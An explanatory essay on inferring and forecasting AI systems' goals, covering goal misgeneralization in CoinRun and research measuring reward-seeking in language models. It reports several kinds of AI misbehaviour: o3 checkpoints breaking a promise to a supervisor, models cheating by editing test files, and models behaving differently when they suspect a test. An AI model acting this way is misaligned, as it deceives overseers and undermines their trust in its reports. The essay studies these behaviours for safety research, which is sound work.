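CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, rewarding the network only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the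 end of the level.

| | Coin at the end (training) | Coin elsewhere (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the goal is the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the coin |
| Prediction if the goal is the end of the level | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| What the network did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end |

This is a failure of identification. The two goals give the same score on every training level, so a million more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. Varied levels did distinguish them, and the network missed the coin far less often when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. Todd and Wolpin needed wages that differed between families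 for the same reason. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained the network to find cheese near one corner of a maze, and the network kept relying on the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

The problem goes further here than in economics. A commuter places some value on arriving dry, even if an economist's data cannot reveal it. In CoinRun, the researchers wrote the reward and knew it exactly, but the training levels did not determine which goal the network would acquire. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal. In another maze, they trained a network to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the color more than the shape, although nothing in the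 reward favored either.

A forecaster who ignored goals and predicted that the network would run to the end as usual would have done better than one who reasoned from the reward. The goal "reach the end" fits the behavior, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and some goal can always be made to fit afterward, as Shah's recipe shows. A further experiment was more informative because it tested whether the network was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The researchers made the wall passable, and the network went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there.

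That result rules out the wall as the goal, but it doesn't show that the network had a goal, because a fixed habit of moving right would produce the same result. Langosco and colleagues proposed distinguishing the two by comparing how likely a path is if the system is pursuing some reward with how likely it is if the system is following a fixed rule. They did the calculation only in a small grid world because it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger ones.

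The goal "move right" is also incomplete. The network missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence. The network's *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming, also seemed to have a different goal from its *actor*, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, but the actor ran on through. A researcher who looked inside the network and inferred its goal from the critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

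### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The same problem is harder to solve in language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves like one that tries to do what the developers want. Moving the coin during training solved the problem in CoinRun because the reward moved with it. But a grader scores every training task, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward no matter how varied the tasks are.

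Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore separated the two goals after training. They changed the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward, without changing its goal, and checked whether its behavior changed to match. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior does so.

Their simplest tests used choices of programming style that make no difference to whether a program works. In the language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Both copies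 then wrote programs. The measure is

gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when users prefer them).

The gap is near 100 percentage points for a model that follows the grader, near −100 for one that follows users, and near zero for one that ignores both.

The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In early experiments, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party, and the models adopted that party's preferred style, whichever party it was. The models' written reasoning showed that when a model learned that one party liked comprehensions, it inferred that the party it was trying to please would like them too. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences blocks this inference. The documents also never showed AI models using either style, since a model might have copied them.

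To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version rather than to the method, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

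They then studied copies (*checkpoints*) of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. This training run did not include safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that the public used. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish its task. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and for others they described the reverse.

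| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favor of the grader also tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

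Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. A forecaster who projected that rate would have been about right for the first group of copies and wrong by almost 80 percentage points for the second. A forecaster who knew that the model was reward-seeking would have predicted the right direction in both cases. This resembles Lucas's examples, where the fitted relation fails because expectations change while the goal stays the same.

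The comparison is a limited test of goal-based prediction. The researchers measured how much the model's behavior depended on its beliefs and did not forecast the 87 or the 9. The documents also did more than change the model's beliefs about the grader. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, and the researchers suspect this happened because the documents made honesty more prominent.

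A test on other people's models is closer to a held-out forecast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models with rewards for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues expected these models to be more reward-seeking than the originals, and applied their method without changing the documents or settings.

| Model | Average gap in favor of the grader, original | Average gap in favor of the grader, after learning to cheat |
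|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions and loops on short tasks. From a goal of satisfying the grader, we can infer something about how a model will write a list, which we can't do from a habit of editing test files. The prediction covered only the direction of the change, and the results for Kimi were unclear on one other set of tasks. Still, this is the best evidence here that attributing a goal to a trained system can predict a kind of behavior that a record of its past behavior would not.

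### Estimating preferences in one setting and forecasting another

Other researchers have followed the economists' procedure more closely. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated language models' preferences in one game and used them to predict choices in others. Each game sets the model's own payoff against its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. Leaving out the last two, the utility function is

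U = (1 − a)X + aY,

where X is the model's payoff, Y is the partner's and a is the model's altruism.

In one of the games, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. Suppose a is 0.4, and a contributed token returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. The giver loses a net 0.6 by contributing a token, so utility changes by 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.04, and the model keeps the token. If the partner's return rises to 1.2, utility changes by +0.12, and the model contributes. The same value of a predicts different behavior under different rules.

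The design addresses two problems that economists also faced. The researchers tell the model the fixed rule its partner follows, so they don't have to guess what the model expects the partner to do. A model might also contribute little because it is selfish or because it fails to think ahead, so the researchers estimate selfishness and foresight together. Their equations allow for a model that considers only the current round, repeats its last move or chooses at random.

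The study tested three open models, instructing them to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. Preferences estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks (ten established, five designed for the study) did not do so consistently. McFadden had recommended using carefully designed hypothetical choices to forecast demand for new products, but the equivalent tasks for language models seem less dependable than observing how the models play games.

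Abels and colleagues' model also predicted held-out choices better than restricted alternatives and a model of perfect planning, which shows that it helps to allow for imperfect decisions. This result does not show whether a preference model predicts better than a simple behavioral rule, such as assuming that a system will contribute its usual amount. The Boston forecasts show that such a rule can predict very well.

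A few studies have included simpler methods for comparison. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares a method that represents an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions with two that use only the context. After seeing half the path of a new agent, the first method identified the agent's goal 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the better of the other two. After the whole path, the figures were 57 and 43 percent. But predicting behavior from a goal also requires working out what the agent will do once the goal is identified.

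A model's preferences may predict its choices better than they predict its performance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines whether a model performs better when success leads to an outcome it ranks highly, and reports a gap between measured preferences and behavior. Earlier work it reviews found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. The Indian teachers, by contrast, came to work more often when they were paid for attendance.

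There are signs that goal-based prediction gets easier as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that accurately predicting a model's decisions in one subject area from its behavior in two others required less information about the new area when the model was more capable. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But many of these preferences, including one for leisure, did not follow from the models' training objectives, so a forecaster would have to measure them, as in CoinRun.

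### Goals that change with training and with the prompt

Retraining an AI system can change its goal, whereas Lucas hoped that a new tax would change people's circumstances but not their tastes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) retrained an open model to have a chosen attitude to financial risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. The o3 checkpoints show a similar change that nobody had set as a target. An estimate from the early checkpoint, with its gap of 16 points, would have been a poor basis for predicting the late one. A forecaster therefore needs new evidence about the goal after each round of training.

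Unlike a person, a model has internal parameters that stay exactly the same between rounds of training, but the preferences it shows may still depend on the wording of the question. Buchanan and Foster studied this dependence using the fact that language models choose words by McFadden's logit formula. A model gives each possible next word a score, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities. McFadden had to estimate commuters' utilities from their choices, but anyone with access to an open model can read its scores directly.

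Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were averse to risk, some more than others, and they ranked the investments consistently. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change its score, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other. The logit formula would rule out the second effect if the scores stayed fixed, because it implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but adding an option changes the prompt and therefore all the scores. The estimated preferences therefore depend on the menu as well as the model. According to Buchanan and Foster, this makes a visible difference only when a model is nearly indifferent.

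Other changes in the prompt have larger effects. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing a dating partner for someone. When the prompt described that person as a woman instead of a man, the model switched from favoring looks to favoring financial success, and its explanation did not mention gender. A model can also take on a *persona*, a character described in the prompt, with its own preferences.

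*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the preferences of a model's different personas have something in common, so a forecaster may not have to start again with each one. Researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity, to predict which tasks the model prefers in its usual role as an assistant. The probe also predicted other personas' preferences, and was more accurate than assuming that they matched the assistant's. In one model, artificially changing the activity that the probe uses changed the choices of every persona tested.

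Looking for a single goal may therefore be a mistake. Economists had the same problem when they modeled a couple, or a whole population, as one person. Their forecasts failed when a policy changed whose preferences counted, and forecasts of a language model's behavior could fail in the same way when the prompt changes.

### Identical copies and staged regimes

AI researchers have a large advantage over economists because they can copy the system they study and run it under as many regimes as they like. The Mexican government tested a single schedule of payments in 506 villages. For the programming-style tests alone, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 versions of each of four checkpoints. The two copies in each comparison start out identical, so the researchers do not have to rely on random assignment to make the groups alike.

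Varying the regime can also reveal a system's beliefs. Suppose a medical AI system is known to maximize recoveries and must choose between treatment A, whose success rate the researchers set and disclose, and treatment B. If copies of the system choose B until A's success rate passes 65 percent, the system evidently expects B to work 65 percent of the time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem that extends this idea. For almost all decision problems of a certain type, an agent that responds nearly optimally to every such change reveals an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its utility. If it responds perfectly optimally, the model is exact.

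The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the agent's utility and that the agent responds well to a great many changes, including ones that hide information from it. When the researcher knows neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs, the same choices may fit several combinations of the two. It therefore helped that Højmark and colleagues set beliefs through training and that Abels and colleagues disclosed the partner's rule.

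When researchers cannot set up the new situation, it helps to have observed the system in similar ones. Bellot and colleagues give a condition under which past behavior is enough to rule out a decision. Suppose a drug now guarantees that every patient their medical AI system treats has normal blood pressure, and that 90 percent of its past patients had normal blood pressure without the drug. Among all past patients with normal blood pressure, the first treatment helped 80 percent and the second helped 30 percent.

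The forecaster can't tell from past patients what the system expects for the other 10 percent once the drug has changed their blood pressure. At worst, it expects the first treatment to help none of them, for an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent. At best, it expects the second to help them all, for a rate of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 37 percent. It will therefore choose the first treatment whatever it believes about these patients. If only 40 percent of past patients had normal blood pressure, the same calculation gives 32 percent for the first treatment and 72 percent for the second, so the forecaster can't rule out either choice. The result assumes that the system learned the treatments' past effects correctly and chooses the option it considers best.

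A thousand runs of one model reduce the effect of chance, but they are still observations of only one model. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning comes from a single training run, and that their tasks were mostly short and simple compared with the work they are most concerned about.

A more serious difficulty is that a system may recognize a test, which can make the results misleading. People also behave differently when watched, and *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that language models' output varies with how a prompt describes the observer. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a model made a choice that looked like loyalty to users, but its stated reason was that graders would reward siding with them. In another, a model took a stated grader preference to be a trap and sided with OpenAI's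 leadership. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such reasoning is.

This was one reason to instill the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found no clear signs in the models' output that the models doubted the invented facts, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models. If a system recognizes every staged regime as a test, running copies of it through thousands of staged regimes yields data about only one regime, the one in which it is being tested.
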